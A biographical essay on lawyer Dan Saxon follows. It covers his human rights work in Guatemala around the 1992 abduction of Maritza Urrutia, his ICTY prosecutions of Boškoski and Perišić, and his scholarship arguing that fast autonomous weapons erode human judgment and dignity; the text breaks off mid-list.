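# Dan Saxon: from war crimes prosecutor to scholar of autonomous weapons law

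## Legal training and human rights work in Guatemala, 1981 to 1998

Dan Saxon (born 1958) is an American lawyer who teaches international justice at Leiden University College in The Hague. He worked on human rights in Guatemala in the early 1990s. He then prosecuted war crimes at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a court that the UN Security Council set up in The Hague in 1993. He later turned to the law of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Saxon argues that handing complex moral judgments in war to such machines damages human dignity.

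The outline below draws mainly on Saxon's Leiden University staff profile and the curriculum vitae in his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016).

| Years | Work |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Legal adviser at the human rights office of the Archdiocese of Guatemala |
| 1998–2010 | Prosecutor at the ICTY, for the last four years as a senior prosecutor |
| 2010–2012 | Visiting professor and fellow at the Cambridge law faculty |
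| 2011–2012 | Legal adviser to the UN Commission of Inquiry for Syria |
| 2013–2017 | Assistant professor at Leiden University College; doctorate from Leiden in 2016 |
| 2017–2022 | Senior legal adviser at the Specialist Prosecutor's Office for Kosovo, in The Hague |
| 2022 | Return to Leiden University College; the book *Fighting Machines* (dated 2022, published December 2021) |

Nearly all of Saxon's work falls under one of three bodies of law. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict or the laws of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and how they must treat people under their control. International human rights law sets out what states owe people under their authority, in peace and in war. International criminal law allows courts to try individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. One act can fall under all three.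 If soldiers torture a prisoner in a civil war, they break humanitarian law, their state is responsible for a human rights violation, and the soldiers may face a criminal trial.

### Training and work for the Church

Saxon earned a bachelor's degree from Colgate University in 1981 and a law degree from the University of California, Davis, in 1988. He then worked in Guatemala before earning a master's in international human rights law, summa cum laude, from Notre Dame in 1995.

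The best evidence of Saxon's work in Guatemala is his own testimony to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, summarised in *Case of Maritza Urrutia v. Guatemala* (2003). He testified that he had advised the Catholic Church on establishing human rights offices in the country. In July 1992 he was legal adviser to the Guatemalan Archdiocesan Human Rights Office (ODHAG, from its Spanish initials), which later prepared *Guatemala: Nunca más*, one of the main documentary records of the civil war.

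It is harder to tell when Saxon's job in Guatemala began and ended. In his 2016 curriculum vitae, he claimed more than 25 years of experience investigating and prosecuting serious international crimes and training others in the field. That experience would have begun in 1991 or earlier, so he seems to count his Guatemalan years as the start of his career as an investigator, though he lists no post there. Neither biography has an entry for the time between his Notre Dame degree and his work at the ICTY.

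### The war and the practice of disappearance

Guatemala's civil war ran from 1960 to 1996. Its background includes a 1954 coup in which the United States helped overthrow the elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. By 1992 the government was negotiating with the Unidad Revolucionaria Nacional Guatemalteca (URNG), a coalition of guerrilla groups, but the violence continued.

In a forced disappearance, agents of the state, or armed men working for them, seize someone, and the authorities then deny holding them. The denial leaves the prisoner with no charge to answer and no judge to appeal to, and the family with nowhere to look. Amnesty International's *Guatemala*, an urgent appeal from July 1992, put the victims of disappearance, torture and extrajudicial killing over the previous 30 years in the tens of thousands.

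Some captives reappeared. The Inter-American Court found that during the peace talks the army ran what it called psychological operations to weaken the rebels' position and morale. It presented supposed URNG members to the press and made them declare that they wanted to leave the guerrillas. The army also held captured guerrillas in secret and tortured them for information. The case that became the subject of Saxon's first book involved both practices.

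### The abduction of Maritza Urrutia

Maritza Urrutia was a 33-year-old primary school teacher who lived with her parents and her young son in Guatemala City. She also did political work for the Ejército Guerrillero de los Pobres (EGP, the Guerrilla Army of the Poor), one of the URNG's member groups, and said so openly in court. The publisher's description of Saxon's *To Save Her Life* uses a milder phrase for the EGP, "a political opposition group".

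On the morning of Thursday 23 July 1992 she left her son at school and started home. Three armed men in civilian clothes forced her into a white car with darkened windows, driven by a fourth man. She lost a shoe in the street, which the police later sent to a court. Her captors hooded her and held her for eight days in a secret army detention centre called La Isla ("the Island"), behind a military police base. According to the Inter-American Court, at least eight specialists and two officers took part, all from army intelligence.

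They kept her handcuffed to a bed, with the light on and a radio at full volume so she could not sleep. During long interrogations about the EGP and her former husband, they showed her letters she had sent him through the guerrillas' internal mail, pictures of her family, and photographs of mutilated bodies. They told her that her family would find her like that if she did not cooperate. At first they also claimed to be holding her son. She learned this was false only when they made her telephone her parents and ask them to collect him.

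On the Friday Urrutia told them that she wanted an amnesty, and they asked whether she would make a video. They wrote the script, in which she described her part in the EGP, implicated her former husband and her brother Edmundo, presented her disappearance as a way of leaving the organisation, and urged her comrades to give up the armed struggle. She seldom wore much make-up, so she put on a lot and changed her hair, hoping that people who knew her would see that something was wrong. Her father noticed. The filming took four days because she kept forgetting the text and looked frightened.

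That same Friday, Edmundo went to ODHAG for help. Saxon and a colleague drew up a writ of habeas corpus, a demand that the authorities bring a detained person before a judge, and faxed it to the Supreme Court, which never replied. The national human rights ombudsman filed a second writ, which also failed. On 27 July a Guatemalan legal organisation, the Center for Human Rights Legal Action, petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which screens cases for the Inter-American Court. Meanwhile, Edmundo visited the newspapers and telephoned everyone he knew in the United States who might help.

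Two television news programmes broadcast the video at 10 pm on 29 July. Amnesty International thought Urrutia looked drugged and feared for the people she had named, because people the authorities called guerrillas had often ended up dead. The court made no finding about drugs. A doctor who examined her on 1 August reported bruised ankles, acute anxiety and depression.

The next day her captors dropped her near the office of the attorney general, Acisclo Valladares. They ordered her to ask for an amnesty and threatened to kill her if she departed from the plan. Valladares received her personally and took her to a criminal court, where she signed a document. The judge didn't ask where she had been, and she noticed that the time on the document was an hour or two before her arrival. Back at the attorney general's office, she confirmed the contents of the video to a room full of journalists.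 Saxon first saw her there, and remembered her as exhausted and under severe stress.

ODHAG then sheltered her for about a week while Saxon and others arranged her departure. On 6 August two senior government officials came to the office to offer her protection, but she refused to see them. She flew to the United States on 7 August and later spent six years as a refugee in Mexico.

### Who got her out

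According to the University of California Press's description of *To Save Her Life*, Urrutia lived because her family reached influential intermediaries, including Saxon. The publisher credits her release to the Church, the US State Department, the US Congress, non-governmental organisations, guerrilla groups, politicians, students and the media.

The campaign probably did not give Urrutia's captors the idea of letting her reappear. They proposed the video on 24 July, the day Edmundo first went to ODHAG and four days before Amnesty International's appeal. Showing a captive alive on television was already an army practice, and it served the army's purposes in the peace talks. But the campaign may well have affected what the captors did with her once they had their film. On the Wednesday, after the recording was finished, Urrutia believed they were about to kill her, and Saxon testified that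 people abducted in Guatemala generally did not come back. Two members of the intelligence unit later told him that their unit had carried out the whole operation, including the release. The court's summary of his testimony does not give their reasons for releasing her.

The American role is the hardest to establish. The judgment mentions the US embassy once, in Edmundo's testimony. His wife was a US citizen, and after the broadcast somebody, apparently from the embassy, came to the couple's home and took them to a hotel under heavy protection. (The "Embassy official" in the passage could be either the visitor or the wife.) This is good evidence that the embassy helped Edmundo, who soon went into exile too, but it does not show that American diplomats obtained his sister's release.

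### The judgment of 2003

Guatemala never tried anyone for the abduction. A court opened a file in August 1992 and summoned Urrutia to testify on the day she left the country. The investigation stopped when she did not appear. In 2000 President Alfonso Portillo acknowledged the state's "institutional responsibility". But at the hearing in February 2003, the government's representative argued that nobody had proved state agents tortured her, and that the state could not accept responsibility for its agents until a domestic court had convicted them.

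The Inter-American Court rejected this. The judges wrote that a court can hold a state responsible without establishing the guilt or intention of the individual perpetrators, or even identifying them. This distinguishes human rights law from criminal law. Guatemala's failure to convict anyone was therefore no defence, and it was a further violation because the state had a duty to investigate.

The court first held that the secret detention and its conditions were cruel and inhuman. It then ruled that her treatment was also mental torture, although nobody had beaten her. The Inter-American torture convention covers methods intended to obliterate a victim's personality even if they cause no physical pain, and the judges found that her captors had planned their treatment of her for that purpose.

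The Commission had also argued that the video breached freedom of expression. It said that forcing a person to speak in public against her will harms human dignity because it denies her the right to her own thoughts. The judges accepted the facts but did not find a separate breach of that freedom. They treated the forced statement as part of the inhumane treatment and as forced self-incrimination. The self-incrimination finding stretched the law a little, because that guarantee usually protects people already on trial.

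The Inter-American Court ordered Guatemala to investigate the case and punish those responsible. It was still supervising compliance in January 2009 (*Case of Maritza Urrutia v. Guatemala*, 2009). *Maritza Urrutia*, the case file kept by the Center for Justice and International Law (CEJIL), describes the crimes as still unpunished.

### *To Save Her Life*

Saxon published his account, *To Save Her Life: Disappearance, Deliverance, and the United States in Guatemala*, with the University of California Press in 2007, while he was working at the ICTY. The book's chapter headings show that the first part follows the week of the abduction almost day by day. The story reaches back to 1954, when Urrutia's grandparents were activists.

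Saxon had begun the research in 1994 for his master's thesis. He interviewed Valladares and Jorge Serrano, who had been president at the time of the abduction, as well as the judge who granted the amnesty, the ombudsman, State Department officials and human rights workers. He also read the criminal court's file, where he found a police report of 24 July describing the abduction. He testified that it differed considerably from what Valladares told the president that August. The accounts he heard in the interviews were often contradictory, and he concluded that nobody in authority had tried to clear the case up.

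Few writers on a disappearance have had Saxon's access to officials on the other side and to two of the men who took part. He was not neutral, as he had been the family's principal lawyer during the search and married Urrutia in 1999. Urrutia's own testimony and the findings of Guatemala's truth commission, the Commission for Historical Clarification, are evidence of the abduction that does not depend on his word. But the judges cited two sources for their finding that army intelligence carried it out, the truth commission and Saxon. The government did not contest his evidence.

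Saxon's treatment of the United States has had no such test, because the US government was not a party to the case. The publisher describes that government both as a power that had intervened in Guatemala for fifty years and as one of the forces that saved Urrutia. On the book's jacket, Patrick Ball of the Benetech Initiative, a human rights technology group, called US policy in Central America in those years "muddled" and said the book helped explain it. Ball also pointed to rivalries and misunderstandings among the organisations involved, in both countries. Robert Drinan, a Jesuit law professor at Georgetown, placed more emphasis on the US intervention that began in 1954.

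Declassified records obtained by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that State Department analysts were already reporting in 1984 that Guatemalan security services assassinated people they suspected of links to the guerrillas. Officials who worked for Urrutia's release eight years later had every reason to know what kind of institution was holding her, so ignorance does not explain the confusion.

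In the other jacket comments, Eric Stover, who has written about witnesses at the Hague tribunal, called the book compelling and provocative, and James Goldston of the Open Society Justice Initiative praised its suspense and its analysis of human rights policy. Publishers choose such comments to sell books, so they are weak evidence of how scholars received this one. Niamh Reilly (2010), a political scientist at the National University of Ireland, Galway, reviewed it for *Perspectives on Politics* together with *What Happened to the Women?*, a collection on gender and reparations for human rights violations.

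## Prosecuting superiors at the Yugoslavia tribunal, 1998 to 2010

When *To Save Her Life* came out in 2007, Saxon was a senior prosecutor at the ICTY, where he had worked for nine years. Prosecutors at the tribunal had a harder task than the lawyers who took Guatemala to the Inter-American Court, because they had to prove an individual's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This was especially hard when the accused had not physically committed the crime.

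Two of Saxon's cases were against superiors. In one, he accused Macedonia's interior minister, Ljube Boškoski, of failing to punish policemen who had attacked a village. In the other, the prosecution accused General Momčilo Perišić, who ran the Yugoslav army from Belgrade, of helping the Bosnian Serb army commit crimes. Both men were acquitted, for different reasons.

### The attack on Ljuboten

Macedonia had stayed out of the wars of the 1990s, but in January 2001 an ethnic Albanian group, the National Liberation Army (NLA), began fighting the government. On 10 August a mine killed eight Macedonian soldiers near Ljuboten, an ethnic Albanian village about 10 kilometres from Skopje. The police attacked the village on 12 August, the day before the government and ethnic Albanian representatives signed a peace agreement at Ohrid.

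According to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary For Ljube Boškoski and Johan Tarčulovski* (2008), the judges found that at least 60 to 70 reserve policemen, and possibly more than 100, entered the village that morning with an armoured vehicle and a large amount of incendiary material. Some came from Kometa, a private security firm. Johan Tarčulovski, a fairly junior officer who normally guarded the president's wife, led them. They blew open the gate of one house and shot Rami Jusufi, who was unarmed, as he tried to close his front door. Then they moved along the main road, setting fire to houses without searching them.

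Near the centre they found 13 men sheltering in two cellars. They made the men lie on the ground and beat them, and one policeman carved a cross into a man's back. They shot dead two of the group, Sulejman Bajrami and Muharem Ramadani. They marched ten others to a checkpoint at a house on the edge of the village, beating some of them unconscious. Different police beat the men again at a station in Skopje. One of the ten, Atulla Qaili, died the next day. At the far end of the village, police and soldiers fired on five men running across a field and killed three. That afternoon other policemen beat villagers who were trying to flee.

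The judges concluded that the police were mainly retaliating against Albanians for the soldiers' deaths, not searching for guerrillas. They found that the attack was also a warning to anyone in the village who supported the NLA.

### Proving that there was a war

The trial opened on 16 April 2007. *Prosecution Delivers Opening Statement at the Ljuboten Trial* (2007), a report by SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, describes Saxon as lead counsel, and the judgment lists him first among the prosecutors. According to the ICTY transcript (2007), his colleague Joanne Motoike described the attack and the case against Tarčulovski, while Saxon addressed the armed conflict and the case against the minister.

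The prosecution had charged murder, cruel treatment and wanton destruction as violations of the laws or customs of war. Without an armed conflict, these were ordinary crimes and the tribunal had no power to try them. Saxon told the judges he had to prove that both sides were organised well enough to carry out military operations, and that the violence was more intense than banditry, a short-lived insurrection or terrorism. He acknowledged some authority for a further requirement, that the rebels control territory. He did not accept it, but he offered evidence for it anyway, citing an annual report in which officials from Boškoski's own ministry had written that the NLA temporarily occupied 20 per cent of the country.

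Saxon could easily show that the government had an army, with more than 10,000 active soldiers and around 100 tanks. For the NLA, he described a supreme commander, a general staff and at least six brigades, whose commanders kept in touch with headquarters by satellite telephone. He put its peak strength at about 6,000 men and said it had training areas, military police and internal regulations. To show how intense the fighting was, he described it to the judges month by month. He cited the ministry's figures of 69 dead among the security forces, 16 dead civilians and more than 86,000 people displaced inside the country. He also noted that the UN Security Council had taken up the violence as early as March.

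The evidence of the NLA's organisation was uneven. In their trial judgment, *Prosecutor v. Ljube Boškoski and Johan Tarčulovski* (2008), the ICTY judges found that some of the group's supposed regulations were copies of documents from the Kosovo Liberation Army or similar forces. Several still referred to Kosovo, and one set rules for barracks and dormitories that the NLA apparently did not have. A NATO estimate before the court gave the group 2,000 to 2,500 fighters, well under half of Saxon's figure. The judges were more impressed that the NLA had pulled out of the town of Aračinovo after its leader negotiated a withdrawal, had largely kept to the final ceasefire, and had forced the government to commit its whole army and police.

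The intensity of the fighting was also more open to dispute than Saxon's opening suggested. The highest estimate of deaths for the whole of 2001 was 168, and the judges accepted that so few deaths might indicate police work rather than armed conflict. But the government had behaved as if it were at war. Its commanders ordered police units to "destroy terrorists", which went well beyond the peacetime rules on firearms. Macedonian prosecutors had charged men arrested at Ljuboten with serving in an enemy army, an offence that existed only in wartime. The judges found that an armed conflict existed by August 2001, which was all the prosecution needed to prove on this question.

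### The case against the minister

Superior responsibility makes a military commander or civilian official criminally liable for subordinates' crimes. The prosecution must prove that the accused was their superior, that he knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and that he failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The accused counts as a superior if he had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the actual ability to prevent or punish their crimes. An official title may be evidence of that ability but is not conclusive. Saxon later drew on this case law in his writing on weapons.

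The prosecution charged Boškoski only with failing to punish the police after the attack, not with ordering the attack or failing to prevent it.

To argue that Boškoski had effective control, Saxon began with Macedonian statutes. Under them, a minister managed his ministry and had to ensure that its work was lawful, and employees had to carry out his orders unless doing so would be a crime. Saxon then showed documents that Boškoski had signed. One appointed a deputy commander of a special unit called Tiger, another transferred an officer to a local station, and a third set rules for reservists' identity cards. Video clips showed the minister inspecting and addressing special police units.

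The defence replied that the minister was a political figurehead because the law gave most real powers to officials beneath him. The judges called this a "rather surprising position". They noted that the same law used the word "manages" for the head of the government, who was clearly more than an administrator. They held that Boškoski had the power to direct the police, and that his energy and influence in the ministry would have given him effective control even if the statutes had not.

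To show what Boškoski knew, Saxon relied on a video of the minister at the checkpoint house on the day of the attack, pointing towards the village while smoke rose behind him. Saxon said witnesses would describe seeing Boškoski there after police had beaten them and forced them to walk to the house. Saxon also relied on police reports, press coverage and an investigation by Human Rights Watch. Boškoski evidently knew about that investigation, since he had denied its expected findings on the radio on 27 August.

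Despite the video, the judges held that Boškoski had no reason to suspect a crime on the day of the operation. They found that he had arrived near the end, at the president's request. He saw burning houses and ten men lying face down with their heads covered, but the police told him the men were captured terrorists and showed him three guns. Within days, though, he knew that diplomats, journalists and human rights organisations were making serious allegations, which was enough to satisfy the second element.

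On punishment, Saxon attacked the commission that Boškoski had set up on 13 August, made up of three senior policemen under the minister's authority. Saxon said they had never met, questioned a witness or collected evidence, yet they declared the operation justified and lawful. He said Boškoski could have sent a criminal report to the public prosecutor or begun an internal review leading to dismissals. Tarčulovski had kept his job. Ministry rules also required any officer who used a firearm to file a written report for a superior to assess. Saxon said this system had worked during the conflict, but there was no evidence anyone had used it for Ljuboten.

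### Why the judges acquitted Boškoski

The trial lasted 144 days and the prosecution called 56 witnesses, according to the ICTY's case sheet, *Boškoski & Tarčulovski*. On 10 July 2008 the judges convicted Tarčulovski of ordering, planning and instigating three murders, the destruction of 12 residents' property, and cruel treatment. They sentenced him to 12 years in prison. They rejected the prosecution's theory of a joint criminal enterprise, in which people share a criminal plan, because the reservists had acted on his orders.

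They did not convict him of the other four killings in the indictment. The three men in the field might have been fighting, and nobody could tell whether police or army bullets had killed them. The evidence did not show that Tarčulovski's men had intended to kill Qaili, and the police who beat Qaili later were not under Tarčulovski's command.

Boškoski's acquittal rested entirely on the duty to punish. The judges shared Saxon's low opinion of the commission and wrote that its report suggested "deliberate obscurity and dishonest omission". But local police had separately told an investigating judge and the public prosecutor about the deaths in the village on the evening of 12 August, and they sent a second report after Qaili died. The two reports undermined Saxon's claim, made in his opening, that neither Boškoski nor anyone else in the ministry had made even a genuine request for an investigation.

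The reports were poor. The first suggested that the men had probably died in combat and did not mention beatings. But the judges held that Macedonian law should have led the authorities to investigate the deaths, and that an investigation would have revealed the beatings and arson. A superior who had no power to punish could meet his duty through a report likely to trigger an investigation. Boškoski had not ordered these reports, but he knew that the judicial authorities had been informed and had tried to visit the village.

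The head of the Čair police station kept telling the investigating judge that Ljuboten was too dangerous to visit, though an international observer got there on 14 August and a Human Rights Watch researcher on 23 August. The police did no forensic work and took no statements from the villagers. Unlike Guatemala in Urrutia's case, no state had to answer for this failure at the ICTY. The prosecution had not shown that Boškoski ordered the police to neglect the investigation or knew that they were doing so, and the judge and the public prosecutor were outside his ministry.

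The prosecution appealed. The ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ljube Boškoski and Johan Tarčulovski* (2010) lists Paul Rogers as head of the prosecution team and does not list Saxon. According to the ICTY's *Summary of the Appeals Judgement* (2010), which the presiding judge read out on 19 May, the prosecutors argued that a report likely to trigger an investigation was too low a standard, and that in any case these reports could not have triggered one. The appeals judges rejected both arguments. They also dismissed Tarčulovski's appeal, including his claim that Macedonia had been defending itself against terrorists. They held that a state's right to use force does not excuse crimes by the people who use it.

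Judge Liu Daqun joined in the acquittal but wrote separately. SENSE's *Ljuboten Judgment Confirmed* quotes him as finding it "acutely troubling" that a superior could effectively do nothing and still escape conviction. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting's *Tribunal Confirms Macedonia Sentence and Acquittal* reports his view that a superior should instead take "active steps" to see that subordinates face justice. His objection is a good one, because Boškoski benefited from routine paperwork that he had not asked for and may never have read. But Boškoski had no authority over the judge who already had the case, and a second report might have changed little.

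### Perišić: a general in Belgrade

Perišić became chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff in August 1993, when Bosnian Serb forces had been besieging Sarajevo for more than a year. Saxon described the difficulty of prosecuting him in *The loneliest place in the world* (Bongers and Meijer, 2014), an article in the Leiden University newspaper *Mare*. He said the general had mostly stayed in his Belgrade office and had probably never set foot in the hills around Sarajevo.

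Saxon said he could not see how to prove General Perišić's guilt until he watched Aernout van Lynden's Sky News reports from Sarajevo. They showed heavy machine guns and similar weapons hitting houses day and night. Because such guns are inaccurate, Saxon saw the footage as proof of attacks on civilians. He also thought it helped show that Perišić knew of the attacks, since the reports had been on television everywhere and Perišić "would have watched them too". Saxon was inferring that Perišić saw the reports, but this is a reasonable inference about a general following a neighbouring war.

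In the same interview Saxon said that he "led the case". The record supports this only in part. A transcript of 3 November 2008 (ICTY, 2008) shows Mark Harmon questioning a witness for the prosecution and referring to "my opening statement". Saxon's Ljuboten trial had ended that July, and he may well have led the team for part of the Perišić trial, but he left the tribunal in 2010, before the judges delivered their verdict in September 2011.

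At the November hearing, the prosecution also tried to link the accused in Belgrade to events in Sarajevo. Its witness was John Wilson, an Australian general who had headed the UN military observers in Bosnia in 1992. The presiding judge, Bakone Moloto, asked what Wilson's evidence had to do with the accused, since all of it concerned events before the period in the indictment. Harmon answered that it was relevant to notice, meaning what the accused knew. If UN officials had been reporting and complaining about the shelling and sniping of civilians since 1992, a new chief of staff would have known what kind of war he was supporting.

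The trial judges accepted much of this. By a majority, they convicted Perišić of aiding and abetting crimes at Sarajevo and Srebrenica, and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. They did not find that he had effective control over the Bosnian Serb army, so they could not hold him responsible as a superior for those crimes. But they did convict him as a superior for failing to punish Croatian Serb troops who had fired rockets at Zagreb.

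### The dispute over specific direction

Aiding and abetting requires no power over the perpetrators. The Ljuboten judges had stated the usual rule in 2008. The accused must give help that has a substantial effect on the crime and must know that it assists the crime, but need not share the perpetrator's intent. Under that rule, an army chief who knowingly supplied men and equipment to forces that were shelling civilians was at serious risk of conviction.

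In February 2013 the appeals judges acquitted Perišić on all counts. The majority held that aid must also be specifically directed at the crimes. They reasoned that this requirement mattered most when the accused was far from the scene. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing crimes, and the majority read the evidence as showing that Perišić had supported the war effort in general. The Sky News reports were of little use against this argument, because they could help to show what Perišić knew about the shelling but not what he intended his supplies for.

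Liu dissented. SENSE's *No Consistency or Rigour* reports his view that earlier judges had applied specific direction inconsistently, and that requiring it would let people who knowingly helped with the gravest crimes escape responsibility. The Ljuboten judgment supports his first point, since its account of aiding and abetting does not include the requirement.

The majority had foreseen the objection and warned military leaders that they could not avoid liability by "subcontracting" crimes. The Institute for Genocide's *Verdicts Allow Commanders to Evade Justice* replied that the acquittal allowed them to do so. The article goes too far in predicting that convictions for command responsibility will become almost impossible, because the specific direction rule applies to aiding and abetting, not to command responsibility.

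The majority's rule protects officials who want only to help an ally win. Governments often arm allies who commit some crimes, and a test of knowledge and substantial effect could make many of these officials criminals. But the rule also protects a supplier who knows that his help is making atrocities possible and keeps sending it.

A different panel of appeals judges rejected the specific direction requirement in January 2014, in the case of Nikola Šainović and other Serbian officials. In December 2015 the tribunal's appeals judges ordered a retrial of two Serbian security chiefs, Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, partly because the trial judges had applied that requirement. Perišić's acquittal stood, as the appeals judges refused the prosecution's request to reconsider it.

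### Saxon's view of the tribunal

About 120 officials, journalists and supporters of Tarčulovski took a charter flight to The Hague for the 2010 appeal, SENSE reported. His lawyer, Nathan Dershowitz, called the judgment shameful and said that the tribunal was punishing Macedonia because it was small. Saxon's article "Exporting Justice", published in the *Journal of Human Rights* in 2005, had dealt with how Serbian, Croatian and Muslim communities in the former Yugoslavia perceived the tribunal.

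By 2014 he judged the tribunal "reasonably effective", in Bongers and Meijer's words. He said it had reduced impunity, but that legal developments in the countries where the crimes took place mattered more than the cases in The Hague.

The Ljuboten case only modestly supports the first claim. Tarčulovski went to prison, which probably would not have happened without the tribunal, since no Macedonian court had tried any policeman for the attack. But the judges found that he had acted on orders from a superior they could not identify, and the men he led were also still unidentified at the time of the verdict. The case supports Saxon's second point better, but in a way that is awkward for the tribunal. In October 2002 its judges formally asked Macedonia to have its own courts give up the Ljuboten investigation, and the tribunal then tried only two men.

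## From war crimes trials to the law of autonomous weapons, 2010 to 2017

Saxon left the ICTY in 2010 to become a visiting professor at the Cambridge law faculty, where he stayed on as a fellow until 2012. In the preface to his doctoral thesis, he wrote that he first thought during the 2010–2011 academic year about how international law and technology affect each other. The only reason he gave was that an article by "Professor Beard" had inspired him to edit a book on the subject, and he did not mention his years at the tribunal.

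The article was almost certainly Jack Beard's "Law and War in the Virtual Era" (2009), which Saxon cited in the thesis. The laws of war require armies to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. If better sensors and computers make more precautions feasible, armies that have this technology may be legally required to do more. The same technology makes it harder for a commander to claim that he did not know what his troops were doing. Saxon had prosecuted superiors, so he had good reason to notice that, but this is a guess about his motives.

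Saxon also kept working on criminal law. In 2011 he did research at the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague, for a chapter on whether the court prevents crimes. He later wrote that no comprehensive data yet showed that international courts prevent or deter crimes, though the ICC might do so in very specific situations.

In 2011 and 2012 Saxon was also a legal adviser to the UN Commission of Inquiry for Syria. The UN Human Rights Council created the commission in August 2011 to investigate human rights violations since the protests of that March. The Syrian government refused to let the investigators in, so they relied heavily on interviews with people who had left. In August 2012 the commission reported that government forces and allied militia had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity, and that rebels had committed war crimes on a smaller scale.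 It also concluded that the fighting had become an armed conflict. Saxon had needed to prove the same about the fighting in Macedonia in the Ljuboten trial.

### The edited volume of 2013

Saxon's book, *International Humanitarian Law and the Changing Technology of War*, came out in 2013 and included a part on autonomous weapons. In that part, *Autonomy in the Battlespace* (Wagner, 2012) examined how the law of armed conflict applies to weapons that operate independently. William Boothby, a former lawyer for Britain's Royal Air Force, asked how far the law would let unmanned targeting go. According to Saxon's later summary, Boothby concluded that a weapon that finds its own targets could be lawful in a desert or on the high seas, where it is unlikely to meet civilians, but it would still have to recognise an enemy who was trying to surrender.

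Two other chapters dealt with what commanders can know. Kimberly Trapp, an international lawyer, linked the precautions a state must take to how fast it can gather and pass on information. Saxon drew on her chapter when he argued that every autonomous weapon system should let commanders monitor it constantly and in real time.

Charles Garraway, a former British army lawyer, wrote about superior responsibility in what he titled "an Era of Unlimited Information". Saxon cited his warning that much of the information flowing to commanders may be meaningless. A headquarters might, for example, have stored 10,000 hours of drone footage, one minute of which shows a crime. The ICTY asked whether a superior had sufficiently alarming information available. A prosecutor there could point to the footage, and the defence could reply that nobody could have found that minute. The prosecutor's task would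 be easier at the ICC, where a military commander can be liable if he merely should have known about the crime.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Leiden University College hired Saxon as an assistant professor in 2013. The next year he published "A Human Touch", which appeared again in 2016 in a Cambridge University Press collection. The paper is about a phrase in the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. That policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not specify which levels were appropriate. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase.

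Many governments and campaigners preferred "meaningful human control". In his thesis, Saxon rejected both phrases as too vague and pointed out that neither had a basis in international law. He quoted an Israeli statement from a 2015 UN meeting on these weapons that even the delegations using "meaningful human control" disagreed about what it meant. He also thought the debate over wording distracted people from what the machines could do and how engineers should design them. He worried that commanders could "hide" behind an approved level of judgment when a particular attack called for closer supervision.

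The last objection is the most useful, because the need for supervision can change during a single attack. The complaint about vagueness is weaker, because the laws of war are full of vague standards, including the ban on "excessive" civilian harm, which Saxon wanted people to keep applying. His own test, whether a decision is complex and based on values, is no easier to define.

### Speed and the dignity of the living

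Saxon defended the thesis at Leiden on 1 December 2016. His supervisor was Carsten Stahn, a professor of international criminal law. For the technical side, Saxon interviewed robotics researchers, including the head of automation at a European Space Agency centre, and he consulted serving and former officers. Saxon set out four propositions:

1. As autonomous weapons get faster, their use undermines both the opportunities for human reasoning and its value.
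2. When that happens, killing by these weapons violates human dignity and therefore international law.
3. Their use undermines the function of law and its application.
4. They must have a "co-active" design, in which human and machine depend on each other, so that they operate slowly enough for people to obey the law and use their judgment.

Saxon used "the function of law" to mean adjusting rights between people, and between people and states. He argued that only people can do this, and that they need time to do it.

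He concluded that the speed of these weapons was a greater threat than their autonomy. An officer can watch a slow autonomous weapon and stop it. If weapons communicate and attack within microseconds, an officer who is officially supervising them cannot spot a bad decision in time, so people have no choice but to delegate decisions to the machines. Saxon was especially concerned about swarms, large groups of machines that coordinate with each other. But speed cannot be his whole objection, because a slow machine that decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable would also be taking over a human judgment.

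Other critics of autonomous weapons had based their case on the dignity of the people killed. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against the weapons, argued that anyone about to be killed is owed a reason, and that an algorithm's calculation doesn't count as a reason. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that a dignified death requires some human thought about whether to kill. Saxon agreed that the weapons could violate dignity but thought that both men had focused on the wrong people's dignity.

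Saxon's best reply to Asaro was that the laws of war have never required soldiers to give their victims a reason. A soldier may lawfully shell an enemy he cannot see, and civilians killed in a lawful attack will probably never learn how anyone weighed their lives. Saxon also cited courts that treat killing and degrading treatment separately. The ICTY, for example, had held that murder is not in itself the crime of outraging personal dignity. This is weaker support, because a court can classify murder as a different crime without deciding that it leaves the victim's dignity untouched. In a footnote, Saxon acknowledged a contrary 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court called human life the vital basis of human dignity.

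Saxon himself was concerned about people who stop using their judgment. He thought that dignity includes the capacity and the responsibility to reason, and that people develop judgment by using it and reflecting on the results. If commanders leave the gravest decisions to software, they stop being moral agents and gradually lose the ability to make those decisions. He distinguished this from using an autopilot, which follows mechanical rules that need little thought.

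Saxon accepted that keeping decisions with vulnerable soldiers may sometimes lead to more deaths, and that autonomous weapons might let police use deadly force less often. He still argued that dignity must sometimes override even the right to life. He acknowledged that limiting autonomous weapons on these grounds might amount to "principled paternalism or legal moralism".

The legal side of the argument is weaker. Saxon held that the UN Charter obliges states to protect human dignity, but the Charter mentions dignity only in its preamble. He also wrote that operators would become victims over time even if the software followed international law. Yet in his chapter on dignity, he conceded that, "in a practical and strictly legal sense", fast algorithms that decide correctly under the law do no harm. That concession is hard to reconcile with his claim that delegation itself breaks the law.

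Saxon's prediction that commanders will lose their judgment is also an empirical claim, and he offered only indirect evidence for it. He cited Mary Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, who had written that computer interfaces can act as a "moral buffer" and make people feel less responsible for what they do. Feeling less responsible would make the next attack more dangerous, but it is not evidence that officers lose the ability to judge.

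### Co-active design

Saxon took the idea of co-active design from researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, whom he interviewed in 2014. He explained that computers are better at collecting and filtering information and people at recognising context, and that the designer should let them work as a team instead of giving each a separate job. For example, a weapon might detect that it was operating outside the conditions it was built for and request more supervision.

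Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition store in an inhabited village. Saxon listed five questions that US forces ask before such an attack:

- Have they positively identified the target?
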